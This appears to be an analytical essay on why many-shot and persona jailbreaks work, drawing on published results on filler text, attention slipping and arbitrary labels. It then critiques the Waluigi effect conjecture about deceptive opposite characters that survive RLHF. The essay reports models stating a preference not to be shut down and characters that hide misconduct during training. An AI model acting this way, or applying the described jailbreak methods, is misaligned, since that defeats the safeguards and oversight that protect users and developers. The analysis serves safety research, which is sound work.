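A formula can predict how many examples it takes to change a model's answers without showing where the new answers come from. Revival means that the network already had the behavior in latent form and the prompt brought it out. New learning means that the prompt supplied a behavior the network did not have. Harmful answers could become steadily more common in either case, so that trend can't distinguish revival from new learning, but the two predict different results in four kinds of test.

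| Test | If the prompt revives the behavior | If the prompt teaches the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | A few examples, or just a description of a character, can be enough | The prompt has to be long enough to specify the behavior |
| Examples on unrelated subjects | They can work | They fail, because they don't contain what the answer needs |
| A behavior invented after training | No number of examples works | Enough examples work |
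| Base model | It needs fewer examples than the safety-trained model | It needs about as many |

### Recognizing a task and learning one

The same uncertainty exists for harmless tasks, where no training has suppressed anything. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples show the model which familiar task it faces, and the model then relies on what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule for matching inputs to labels from the examples.

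If a model uses recognition alone, its prediction $y$ for a new input $x$ depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input:

$$P(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = P(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

For example, a model given film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" can identify the task as judging sentiment, even if many of the labels are wrong.

Pan and colleagues tested this with three versions of each prompt. One had correct labels. Another had labels drawn at random, which left only recognition to work with. The last replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and left out all instructions, so the model had to learn the rule from the pairs. They assigned the symbols afresh for every test because even "0" turned out to lean toward "negative" before the model had seen any examples. (Reversing every label would have set the two abilities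 directly against each other, but they did not do this.)

The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and three families of models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones kept improving. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with these symbols as with the correct words.

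Models can learn new rules from a prompt, so new learning is at least possible in a many-shot attack. Recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one also seem to be partly separate abilities inside a network. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both through pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

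The effect of many-shot jailbreaking keeps growing over hundreds of examples, which could reflect either learning or slow recognition. Recognition levels off almost at once in Pan and colleagues' results, but they used models without instruction tuning and tasks that no one had trained the models to avoid. Where safety training has lowered the prior probability of a compliant character, recognition may need many examples.

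### Answers that the examples do not contain

Short persona prompts can draw out harmful answers without any harmful examples, which suggests they revive latent behavior rather than teach it. Many-shot prompts work less well when their examples cover subjects unrelated to the final question, but Anil and colleagues' test with mismatched subjects still favors revival, because the varied examples that drew out deceptive answers contained nothing about how to deceive.

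The same reasoning applies to the harmless tasks that follow a similar power law, such as answering trivia questions. A list of trivia questions and answers can show the format and signal that answers should be correct, but it doesn't contain the answer to the next question, which the model has to find in its own weights. A power law can therefore appear even when the examples supply none of the content, so these tasks don't necessarily favor new learning, even though nobody had suppressed the model's ability to do them.

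The results for base models are mixed. Arora and colleagues' fits agree with the revival reading, since instruction tuning lowered the prior on unsafe behavior and enough examples overcame it. Kim and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful examples produced more harmful answers in the base model than in the chat model, as revival predicts, but harmless examples had little effect on the base model and more on the chat model. Kim and colleagues describe the base model as defending itself well in that case, but it had received no safety training, so it may just have written text that didn't answer the question.

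Emergent misalignment suggests a stricter test. If a model also treats examples in a prompt as evidence about the character it is playing, a prompt full of bad car advice should bring out misconduct on other subjects, as fine-tuning on such advice did in GPT-4o. Because the examples would not show that misconduct and the user would not request it, it would be better evidence of a latent character than an answer to a harmful request.

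Narrow examples may not be enough to bring out other bad behavior, however, since examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer deceptively. A useful control would be to adapt an explanation that weakened emergent misalignment in fine-tuning, namely that the insecure code was for a security course. If a similar explanation at the top of a prompt kept the bad behavior from spreading, the model would be responding to what the examples imply about the speaker.

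### Examples as a kind of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compare a many-shot prompt to fine-tuning, which sounds like new learning. Part of their argument is an exact algebraic result from earlier theory.

Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. At the final question, the input is $a$ if the prompt contains no example and $a + \Delta$ if it contains one, so with the example the layer's output is $W(a + \Delta)$. The layer would give the same output from the original input $a$ if its weights were

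$$W' = W + \frac{(W\Delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

because multiplying $W'$ by $a$ gives $Wa + W\Delta$. In one dimension, with a weight of 2 and an input that rises from 3 to 4, the output is 8. A weight of 8/3 would produce 8 from the original input of 3. The example has therefore had the same effect on this question as a change in the weights. Chen and colleagues apply this step token by token through the whole prompt.

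The algebra works for any text, so it can't show that the examples taught the model anything. The equivalent weights also depend on $a$, so they would differ for another question, whereas a model that has really been fine-tuned uses the same weights for every question. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the change points in the direction that real training on the harmful examples would take. That claim relies on an approximation for small changes, but the attack it is meant to explain produces a large change.

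Fine-tuning can revive old behavior, as it did when Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on 100 harmful examples. So even if a prompt worked exactly like fine-tuning, that would not be evidence for new learning over revival.

Chen and colleagues' measurements are also easier to interpret as revival than as new learning. Activations shifted from those typical of harmful requests toward those typical of harmless ones, which suggests that the examples changed whether the network treated the request as harmful, not what it knew about the subject. They plotted this shift only for harmful examples, so it is unclear whether the same amount of harmless text would also have caused it.

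### Length without harmful examples

Harmless text may be enough to elicit harmful answers from some models. Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with ordinary questions and answers, nonsense questions and answers, essays, and plain paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", scrambled Latin used as placeholder text. They propose that long prompts weaken a model's safeguards regardless of content. The table gives the percentage of their 50 test requests that Llama 3.1 70B answered harmfully. Each example was about 256 tokens, so 512 examples filled the 128,000-token window.

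| Examples | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Nonsense examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 83.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 89.5 | 60.5 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 33.0 | 14.0 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 512 | 84.8 | 33.1 | 76.0 |

A single harmless question and answer raised the rate from 3% to 83%, more than one harmful example did. After 512 copies of one harmless example, the rate was 85%, although the copies after the first added no information. New learning can't explain these results, since the harmless examples contained nothing about the crimes in the test requests.

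But all of these filler prompts opened with an instruction that cast the model as an AI with its safety rules switched off. This persona jailbreak produced few harmful answers on its own in Llama 3.1 70B, but the filler may have helped it work. Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction to be helpful, but only with harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers in Llama 3.1 70B was then 4% at 256 examples and 78% at 512, while in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B it was zero at both lengths. They didn't test filler with an ordinary instruction, so the results don't show that length alone can defeat a model's safeguards.

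The kind of filler mattered as well. At full length, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 95% of the time after the placeholder paragraphs but only 15% of the time after the essays. At 8,192 tokens, the rates were 56% after the placeholder paragraphs and 91% after the essays. The other five models gave harmful answers 5% to 27% of the time after the longest run of placeholder text, and for Qwen2.5 14B that was lower than its rate with hardly any filler. With its filters off, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was harder to jailbreak after 512 copies of harmless examples (3%) than with no examples (13%), while 512 different harmful examples raised its rate from 14% to 31%. If length were the main cause, texts of equal length should have had more similar effects.

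The jump at the end of the table may occur because models degrade near the end of their context windows and so fail to refuse. Arora and colleagues found this degradation in many models and discarded the last 10% of their data because of it.

Harmful examples may have worked less well than harmless ones at moderate lengths because the model recognized them as an attack. Kim and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers reported training it to resist many-shot attacks. That would also explain why harmful examples worked better on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B than on the chat version. A long run of ordinary questions and answers would not trigger this resistance, but it would still show an assistant that answers everything.

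### Attention slipping

Longer prompts may weaken refusal because the harmful request gets less of the network's attention. The weights that an attention head gives to the tokens in a prompt add up to 1. If a head spread them evenly, a 20-token request would receive half the total in a 40-token prompt and 0.02% in a 100,000-token prompt. If refusal depends on the network's reading of the request, a long enough prompt might leave the request with too little weight to trigger it.

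Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this in four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the moment when the model begins its reply, they add up the attention that a head gives to the harmful request. They then divide the total with the jailbreak in place by the total without it:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{with jailbreak}}}{p_{\text{without jailbreak}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the request has lost attention. In the main test, an algorithm optimized a 60-token string placed after the request. During this attack, the median ratio across the attention heads of Gemma 2 9B fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

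Hu and colleagues tested whether the same happens in attacks that do not develop step by step. They took finished jailbreak prompts and replaced varying amounts of the text around the request, from all of it to none, with the placeholder "x". As more of the original text remained, the attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. They report the same pattern for many-shot prompts. Because the placeholders kept the prompts at about the same length, the loss of attention must have come mostly from the content of the surrounding text. The result therefore supports Kim and colleagues' general idea of a distracted safeguard, but not their view that length matters most.

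Less attention to the request could be a result of a successful jailbreak instead of its cause. Hu and colleagues tested this by sharpening the attention weights, which concentrates them on fewer tokens. On jailbreak prompts that had all worked before, the success rate fell to an average of 51%, and to 28% in Gemma. Their explanation leaves the cause open, because sharpening may restore attention to the request, or it may fix attention on the surrounding text so completely that the model misses the request.

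A weakened safeguard would still be a kind of revival, because the harmful content has to come from the network. Distraction should make the model answer harmful requests, but unlike a persona, it gives the model no reason to behave badly when the request is harmless. Yet in Anil and colleagues' experiments, the examples also led Claude 2.0 to insult people who asked innocent questions. Filler text would be unlikely to have that effect, because a model wouldn't refuse a question about Cantonese opera in the first place.

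### A code invented this morning

Suppose someone invents a code that replaces each letter with another according to a random list. A chat model sees 300 sentences with their coded versions, then has to encode a new sentence. The list was not in the model's training data, so a model that succeeds must have learned the code from the prompt, and revival can't explain its success. Pan and colleagues' results with arbitrary labels suggest that a large model could manage at least simple tasks of this kind.

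This could still count as revival, since the model already knew about substitution codes and only had to find out which one the examples used. Pan and colleagues similarly concede that what they call task learning may be an advanced form of recognition. One could describe the model as giving a tiny prior probability to each of the roughly $4 \times 10^{26}$ ways to rearrange the alphabet and using the examples to select one.

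The more of an answer's information comes from the prompt, the more reasonable it is to call the process learning rather than revival. Choosing the code's rearrangement out of $4 \times 10^{26}$ takes about 88 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and the examples supply everything that separates a right answer from a wrong one. Choosing a compliant character with a prior of 1 in 10,000 takes about 13 bits. A page of working instructions for a crime contains far more than 13 bits, and when the examples cover different subjects from the question, they supply almost none of that information.

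Suppose the 300 examples show an assistant answering questions in the code, and the user then asks for something the model would normally refuse. If the model replies in code with usable instructions, it learned the code from the prompt and the instructions in pretraining. It may have complied because the examples showed an obliging assistant, or because safety training never covered text in this form, as with the Base64 requests that GPT-4 answered. A single attack would then combine new learning with revival.

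### Mixed causes and a test that could separate them

Revival best explains detailed harmful answers whose content isn't in the prompt, such as those models give after persona prompts or examples on other subjects. New learning better explains how models use codes, invented labels and unfamiliar formats. Insults involve both, because any large model can already write them but learns from the examples to answer innocent questions with them. A weakened safeguard is the most natural explanation for harmful answers after nonsense, though only some models gave them often.

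Most real attacks probably involve more than one of these effects, because a prompt with many examples is also long. Kim and colleagues note that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as a context grows, so part of the power law may reflect length alone. The mixture probably also varies by model. In Pan and colleagues' tests, larger models were better at task learning but not at recognition, so new learning may play a larger part in attacks on larger models. They also cite work in which instruction tuning strengthened models' existing associations more than their ability to learn new rules, which would give recognition a larger role in chat models.

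Researchers could measure how much of a behavior is revived and how much is newly learned by controlling the pretraining data. They would train two networks on the same text, except that one network's text would contain no trace of some harmless skill, such as writing stories with plot twists. Jain and colleagues used a control of this kind for fine-tuning. Both networks would then be trained in the same way to avoid the skill. The researchers could start with Arora and colleagues' toy networks, which take little compute, and add a sixth source of text that only one network sees.

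Each network would then receive three kinds of prompt of equal length, all with an ordinary opening instruction. One would contain correct examples of the skill, such as story requests followed by stories with twists. Another would contain the same requests and stories, shuffled so that each story followed the wrong request. The third would contain unrelated text. If the shuffled examples worked as well as the correct ones, the model would be using them to recognize a kind of writer, as in Pan and colleagues' random-label test. If the unrelated text worked as well, length would be the better explanation.

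Researchers could separate revival from new learning by comparing two networks, only one of which had seen plot twists in pretraining. If that network began to write plot twists after 10 examples and the other only after 200, the difference would show how much of the effect was revival. The researchers would need to judge the stories as well as measure probabilities, because a rise in probability may not change what a model writes. In Kim and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers kept falling as examples accumulated, but the rate of successful attacks stayed near zero.

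## The Waluigi conjecture and its three arguments

The Waluigi conjecture holds that training a model to have a good character makes it easier for a user to elicit the opposite one. If so, some of the behavior that jailbreaks bring out would be a by-product of safety training. The conjecture is stronger than the claim that prompts can revive bad behavior, which requires only that pretraining left a bad character in the network and safety training failed to remove it.

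### Origin and wording

The name "Waluigi effect" dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was threatening its users. It refers to Waluigi, Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. On 20 February janus, the writer behind the simulator idea, replied "Waluigi effect!!" to a Twitter post about the Bing chatbot, and a day later described DAN as ChatGPT's shadow-self, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 March, gave the fullest statement of the idea.

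Nardo claims that after developers train a language model to satisfy a desirable property P, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite of P from the model. The luigi is the character the developers want. The waluigi has the opposite traits but may pass for the luigi until something brings it out.

LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* (2023) defines the effect more loosely, saying that users can easily prompt a chatbot to switch to a diametrically opposite personality. That could be true even if training had made the switch harder. A commenter on Nardo's essay objected along these lines, arguing that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be nice, so meanness became rarer and people found each case more remarkable. Nardo's claim needs a comparison with the same model before training, which the essay doesn't make.

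Nardo's running example is a chatbot that is supposed to dislike croissants. The developer writes the start of a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees. She then says he loves bacon and eggs, and he agrees, calling himself a patriot. The developer inserts the user's question as Alice's next line, and the model replies as Bob. No weights change in this example, although the conjecture is about training. Nardo treats prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF as different ways of pushing a model toward a character with the same kind of pressure.

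In Nardo's terms, Bob is now a superposition, a weighted mixture of all the characters who might have produced his lines. Some of these characters hate croissants, while others only claim to. Nardo offers three arguments that the pretenders matter, and describes them as one explanation put in three ways.

### Why the developer can't just insist

All three arguments assume that a model may read its instructions as fiction. Nardo imagines a character called Jane, who has an IQ of 9000, unlimited computing power and perfect honesty. Nobody like that exists, so a good predictor of web text should infer that the text is fiction, and probably bad fiction, in which supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. Jane may therefore answer questions less accurately than a character described as merely smart and honest. Adding a sentence that swears the story is true won't help, because the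 model can treat that sentence as fiction too. Nardo describes this problem with a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, usually translated as "there is no outside-text". The essay reports no measurements of Jane's accuracy, as one commenter complained.

The premise suits a base model better than a trained one. Another commenter pointed out that the training signal changes the weights directly instead of reaching the model as text, and that extreme training could make a model answer every message with the same sentence about a cat on a mat, whatever story the user told. Commenters also discussed a special marker, found nowhere on the web, that would make the model treat the text after it as true. The model would have to learn the marker's meaning from examples, and might not apply it to questions much harder than those examples. Nardo thought that much of the problem of aligning AI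 would be solved if training could make a model accept some text as literally true. Training does seem to achieve this in part, since GPT-4 followed a villain's description far more often when it came in the system prompt than in a user's message.

### Rules and the people who break them

If a novel opened with Bob's dialogue, Nardo would guess that Bob lives under a regime that polices breakfast, is deceiving the police and will lead an uprising by the last chapter. Similarly, outside fiction, a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that users discuss them, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that there are gangs. Nardo argues that a model learns the general pattern that rules appear near their violations, and applies it to rules it has never seen, such as a ban on croissants.

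This is a good observation, but a rule can be evidence of violations and still reduce them. Suppose 10% of forums have users who want to talk about pink elephants, and moderators ban the subject on half of those forums and on 1% of the rest. Someone who sees the ban should raise the probability that such users are present from 10% to about 85%, yet the ban may have halved the number of posts about elephants. A base model continuing the page predicts from the correlation between bans and such users, so a rule in its prompt can backfire.

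It is much less clear that training can backfire in this way. RLHF can lower the probability of pro-croissant answers without giving the model a rule against croissants from which to infer a rebellion. A February 2023 post reproduced by Know Your Meme similarly singles out restrictions written into the prompt, where their enforcement is visible to the model.

The setting also affects how often rules are broken. A follow-up post on the same forum, in September 2023, discussed whether stricter rules go with worse violations. Trolls do break rules simply because the rules exist, but trolling is less fun or less worthwhile on a financial advice forum or a programming question site, and open resistance becomes rare under a harsh enough dictatorship. Conversations with an assistant are more like the programming site than a dystopian novel. When a commenter reported that ChatGPT produced fewer waluigis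 when prompted to continue a forum thread, Nardo agreed that format matters but replied that it gives no protection, since an attacker can choose to write fiction. This is a fair point about jailbreaks, but in making it Nardo concedes that the effect depends largely on the attacker's choice of genre, which training for a good character does not supply.

### What a waluigi costs in bits

In the argument from complexity, the most original part of the essay, Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a valence, a number for how strongly the character has the trait or its reverse. ChatGPT's list might include polite (+0.8), politically liberal (+0.4), racist (−0.7), smart (+0.3) and deceitful (−0.2). Defining politeness or racism from scratch would take a lot of information, while the valence takes only one number, or perhaps a single bit for its sign. It is therefore hard to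 find the luigi among all possible characters, but once training or a prompt has found it, turning it into the waluigi only takes flipping some signs.

Nardo first puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object:

$$K(\text{waluigi} \mid \text{luigi}) \ll K(\text{waluigi})$$

The left side is the length of the program when the luigi's description is already available. Nardo then says that a different measure is probably closer to what happens inside the model, and calls it semiotic complexity:

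$$S(X) = -\log_2 P(X)$$

Here $P$ is the model's prior over characters. A character with a prior of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits to specify, and each halving of the prior adds one bit. Using this prior is better than using the length of the shortest possible program, because what a user can elicit depends on what the network has learned.

Suppose an honest croissant-hating Bob has a prior of 1 in $2^{30}$ and a Bob who is only pretending, the waluigi, is eight times rarer, so that specifying them takes 30 and 33 bits. If the opening dialogue rules out everyone else, the waluigi's probability rises to 1 in 9, or 3.2 bits. That makes it almost a billion times more likely than before, as Nardo says. But the honest Bob is still eight times as likely as the waluigi, because both would have spoken those lines. The waluigi's low bit count alone therefore gives no reason to expect it to speak.

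One commenter doubted that signs take so little information to specify. For a language model the natural unit is the token, and a short prompt for a conversation with Captain Picard takes four tokens, while making him evil takes one more. The sign is then a fifth of the prompt, or a third without the two tokens that set up the conversation. In another of the commenter's examples, the sign arguably took more tokens than the traits. Nardo responded to a related doubt, whether Kolmogorov complexity belongs in the argument at all. He answered that the two measures should agree in the limit up to a constant factor, because storytelling can express any computation, and that the constant is unlikely to spoil the explanation. But the constant could easily spoil it when the dispute is over a few bits.

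The September follow-up raised a more damaging problem. "Kind" has a high Kolmogorov complexity, but a base model already knows the word, so both kind and unkind characters are easy to elicit before any further training. Training for kindness can't make unkindness much easier to elicit than it already is. The effect should therefore be absent for simple traits the model already knows, and appear only after heavy training toward something more elaborate, such as ChatGPT's whole character. The threshold would depend on the property, the model and the training data. The measurements on OLMo-3 fit this objection, since a working direction for "evil" existed within the first 1% of pretraining, long before any training toward a luigi.

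The same critic noted a cost that the comparison leaves out. A user who wants the waluigi from a trained model must first get past the training. Call that cost $J$, also in bits. Training has made the waluigi easier to reach only if

$$J + S(\text{waluigi} \mid \text{luigi}) < S(\text{waluigi})$$

Suppose $J$ is 10 bits. The pretending Bob now takes about 13 bits, compared with 33 from scratch, so the conjecture holds. A rude character might have taken 5 bits in the base model but takes more than 10 after training, so the conjecture fails for rudeness. Most of what safety training is meant to prevent, such as insults or help with a burglary, is probably more like the rude character than the secret croissant lover. Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the prior of unsafe behavior in Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect in that case.

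### Which opposite?

Reversing every sign on Nardo's list for ChatGPT gives a character who is rude, conservative, racist, rather stupid and slightly deceitful. Someone who wants help with a crime would not want the stupidity. As a commenter observed, DAN was still friendly and informative, much closer to ChatGPT than to a homicidal villain, and evil twins in fiction usually differ from the original in one key respect. But picking one sign to reverse out of, say, 1,000 traits takes about 10 bits, compared with one bit for reversing all of them, so how many bits it takes to specify the waluigi depends on which character counts as the opposite.

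Often a persona has no clear opposite. The September critic asked whether the opposite of a Christian preacher is a Satanist, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist. Gandalf's opposite could be Saruman, a wizard who went bad, or Sauron, the enemy both were sent to resist. A therapist's opposite could be the client, or someone who covertly harms the client's mental health. The only opposite of a bot that answers every message with "plant :3" is a bot that doesn't. The critic proposed replacing the "exact" opposite with an intuitive one, which makes the conjecture more sensible but harder to test unless the researcher names the opposite in advance. Bing's chatbot had certainly left its intended character when it professed love to a user, but professing love is not the opposite of being polite.

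It also matters whether training makes waluigis more probable or more competent. The critic distinguished the total probability of all characters with the opposite property from how well those characters perform it. A developer would handle a chatbot that is sarcastic one time in ten differently from one that turns into a skilled saboteur one time in ten thousand. Nardo's arguments are mostly about probability. To see whether better heroes come with worse villains, the critic informally scored some well-known stories out of ten. *The Lord of the Rings* got 10 for good and 10 for evil, *Game of Thrones* 2 and 8, and many children's stories 7 and 1. These scores are one reader's impressions, but they show no obvious correlation. The critic did think that Bing's misbehavior was complex and consistent enough to suggest competence.

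Another difficulty is that the argument from signs works equally well in both directions. Several commenters proposed training a model to be evil and then flipping it, which by this argument should easily produce a good character. Nardo rejected the idea, arguing that someone introduced as pretending to be harmful would still probably do terrible things, such as giving out hazardous information. Others added that fictional villains rarely reform without a long character arc, though one listed several who do, including Megamind and Gru from *Despicable Me*. These answers all rely on what happens in stories. Counting bits alone gives no reason for the hidden character to be the bad one, so Nardo's arguments are not really three versions of one explanation.

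### Heroes and villains

Nardo's argument from stories is that a plot with a protagonist usually has an antagonist, whose traits a reader can guess by inverting the protagonist's. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, live simply and want a family. The antagonist, Cruella De Vil, hates dogs, wants money and fur, and has no children. A model trained on a vast number of plots can predict an antagonist in the same way, so describing the luigi makes a waluigi a natural continuation. Nardo half-jokingly defines a large language model as a structural narratologist, someone who studies the regularities of plots.

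The example falls short because Cruella and Roger are different people. The argument shows that a story about a kind assistant may soon contain a cruel character, but that character need not be the assistant, and in a conversation between two people the user is the more obvious candidate. One commenter made the related point that a chatbot becomes less likely to turn bad if a villain enters the story and the chatbot opposes him. To make the Assistant itself the waluigi, Nardo needs a narrower kind of plot, in which a character who seemed good had been pretending from the start. LessWrong lists this trope, "Evil All Along", among the suspected causes of the effect. Such plots are familiar, but they are much rarer than plots that contain a villain.

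Another commenter thought the idea needed neither superpositions nor narratology, because whatever a writer brings up can become relevant to the plot. A character who makes a fuss about hating something is therefore likely to change his mind, as the narrator of *Green Eggs and Ham* does after refusing the dish for most of the book. This explanation fits Bob and his croissants rather well, but it predicts only that he will change his mind, and involves no hidden traitor or special attraction to evil.

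Whether any of this applies to a chat model depends on which genre of text the model treats a conversation as. A commenter suggested that RLHF in effect adds a new genre, conversations between users and language models. In a typical scene, the user asks for something improper and the model declines, and the genre has no tradition of assistants who turn out to be evil. On this account, a jailbreak with a fictional plot works by moving the model out of this genre and into fiction, where villains are common. Nardo had written such a jailbreak, in which rebels come to free the imprisoned chatbot, and regarded its success as good evidence for the Waluigi conjecture. The genre account explains that success equally well. So does the competing-objectives account, since the prompt asks the model to continue a story in which refusing would make no sense.

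### Does reinforcement learning keep the waluigi?

Nardo also claims that RLHF will fail to eliminate deceptive waluigis and may make chatbots worse. Suppose human raters reward Bob for anti-croissant answers. A Bob who secretly loves croissants but hides it for fear of the breakfast police will give those answers too, because a confession would be out of character. He earns the same reward as the honest Bob, so Nardo concludes that RLHF selects for the waluigi along with the luigi. Nardo ends the essay by calling RLHF "irreparably inadequate" as a solution to alignment.

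A commenter's simplified example shows how much of this argument is right. A model starts with equal weights on Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, the openly villainous monster of the Mario games, and training eliminates Bowser without changing the relative weights of the other two. Waluigi's share rises from a third to a half, but so does Luigi's, so Waluigi is no more likely relative to Luigi than before. The combined share of the two bad characters falls from two thirds to a half, although the typical bad character is now sneakier.

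Even this assumes that Waluigi never misbehaves during training. Another commenter argued that a waluigi is defined by its higher chance of misbehaving, and that training penalizes it each time it does. If a waluigi misbehaves in 1 of 100 conversations, and training lowers its weight in proportion, its weight relative to the luigi falls to about 1/23,000 of its initial value after 1,000 conversations. One that misbehaves once in a million conversations loses only about 0.1% over the same period. So RLHF selects against all waluigis, though it barely affects the most careful ones. A third commenter reached a similar view without assuming any pretence, arguing that the harmful possibilities that remain after a model is updated on good behavior are those that looked harmless during training, and that they are likely to be strange.

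Some commenters rejected the arithmetic's assumption that characters are separate items that training can keep or discard. Fine-tuning gradually adjusts one network and has no list of characters to choose from. One commenter gave the example of a character who acts like Luigi and then defects and rants about toaster ovens. Raters would have rewarded that character's ordinary answers too, but nobody worries about it, because it was indistinguishable from Luigi in training and so received no reward that Luigi did not. To show that RLHF strengthens deceptive characters, Nardo would need a causal path by which they gain relative to honest ones. Nardo replied by imagining 1,000 characters who watch the badly behaved ones being killed off and learn to deceive. Characters that never act in training can't watch anything, and Nardo allowed that readers could probably ignore the argument if nobody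 could translate it into a mechanism.

One commenter did propose a mechanism. A circuit in the network might produce good behavior when some internal value is positive and the opposite behavior when it is negative. If the value is always positive during training, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit without ever testing it on negative values, so an unusual prompt that made the value negative could bring out a strengthened version of the opposite behavior. The commenter had found neurons in GPT-2 small, an early language model, whose values are normally small and negative but become positive with the right prompt. The commenter had also trained an agent with an extra input to balance a pole, and the agent became incompetent when that input moved far from its training value. Another participant replied that incompetence is only a lack of skill, while a waluigi would need skill at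 doing the wrong thing.

The mechanism remains possible, but later experiments with hidden characters don't support the idea that such characters arise by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues, and Su and colleagues, got models to hide an ability or a malicious persona by including the hidden conduct in the training data, which provides the causal path missing from Nardo's argument.

### The evidence from Perez and colleagues

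Nardo's main empirical support comes from a 2022 paper in which Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models for worrying tendencies. According to the summary that Nardo quotes, the models expressed a preference not to be shut down, a willingness to give up short-term gains for long-term ones, awareness of being language models, and readiness to coordinate with other AIs. Most of these measures generally rose with both model size and the number of RLHF steps.

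However, one commenter pointed out that in the same paper agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness rose with RLHF, while psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism fell. The stated desire to self-replicate also fell. If RLHF were strengthening the opposite of the intended character, these traits should have moved the other way. Most of the changes look like what training for helpfulness would produce. The tests also usually asked for a yes or no on whether the model would make a certain statement, which is different from a chatbot changing character.

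A defender could reply that a deceptive waluigi would pass a questionnaire on psychopathy, which is probably true, but then good results would support the theory as much as bad ones. The same problem came up when a commenter tried Nardo's jailbreak and the freed prisoner refused a later request. Nardo asked why the refusal should come from a luigi and not from a deceptive waluigi. The commenter put the odds of a luigi at about 90%, because it seemed the simpler explanation given how ChatGPT behaves in nearly all its conversations.

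Nardo's other evidence is weaker. Nardo cites a report by janus that RLHF makes models more likely to fall into repetitive states, but was unsure how closely this resembles the Waluigi effect. Commenters replied that the model in that report had not been through RLHF, and that its successor, which had, was less repetitive when asked for random numbers. Nardo also thought RLHF might have made Bing's chatbot worse. But many people on the forum suspected that the chatbot was a more capable model with little or no RLHF, in which case RLHF would not explain its behavior.

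All the early examples share a confound. More capable models understand subtler and stranger prompts, which also opens them to stranger jailbreaks, whether or not anyone has trained them toward a good character. GPT-4, for example, can read requests in Base64, and this involves no opposite character. A commenter who raised the confound also cited ChatGPT as a counterexample, because fine-tuning seemed to have made it more robust to prompt attacks, whereas the conjecture as Nardo worded it implies the reverse. The commenter suggested that Nardo register predictions in advance and then test various base and fine-tuned models blind.

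## Whether long conversations end in the opposite character

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo also tentatively conjectures that the longer a conversation runs, the more likely it is that the waluigi has appeared, and that once it appears it stays. If this collapse conjecture holds, an ordinary user who talks to a chatbot for long enough will end up talking to its opposite, even if no one is trying to bring it out.

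### One bad line

The argument relies on an asymmetry between the two characters. In the croissant example, some lines are likely from the waluigi and very unlikely from the luigi, such as confessing a love of croissants or joining a rebellion. Because the chatbot is a mixture of both characters, it has some chance of producing such a line at every step. When it does, the luigi's weight drops to almost nothing. No single line does the same to the waluigi, which is imitating the luigi and can say anything the luigi says. Nardo concludes that waluigis are attractor states, which a system tends to fall into and stay in.

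Nardo links this asymmetry to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average output gives for the character $P$ that is really speaking, compared with a rival $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose, as one commenter did, that a luigi always outputs A and a waluigi outputs A or B equally often. A single B rules out a luigi, so while a waluigi is speaking, the average evidence for it per output is infinite. Each A is only one bit of evidence for a luigi, but the bits add up. A waluigi would produce ten As in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so a long run of good behavior is strong evidence for a luigi.

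### The chance of ever seeing B

If an irreversible event has a fixed chance of happening at every step, it will happen eventually. At 1% per step, the probability is 63% after 100 steps and over 99% after 500. A commenter objected that Nardo's argument assumes a fixed chance of collapse, which is valid only if the luigi starts with no weight. Otherwise each good line is evidence for the luigi and makes a bad line less likely next.

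In the A and B example, each character starts with a weight of one half, and each A doubles the odds in favor of the luigi.

| Outputs so far, all A | Waluigi's weight | Chance that the next output is B | Chance that a B would have appeared by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

The chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because the luigi started with half the weight and never outputs B. For a predictor that updates exactly, the probability that a waluigi ever reveals itself can't exceed its starting weight, unless the user's messages raise that weight. If training had reduced the waluigi's weight to 1 in 10,000, at most one conversation in 10,000 would collapse, however long they ran.

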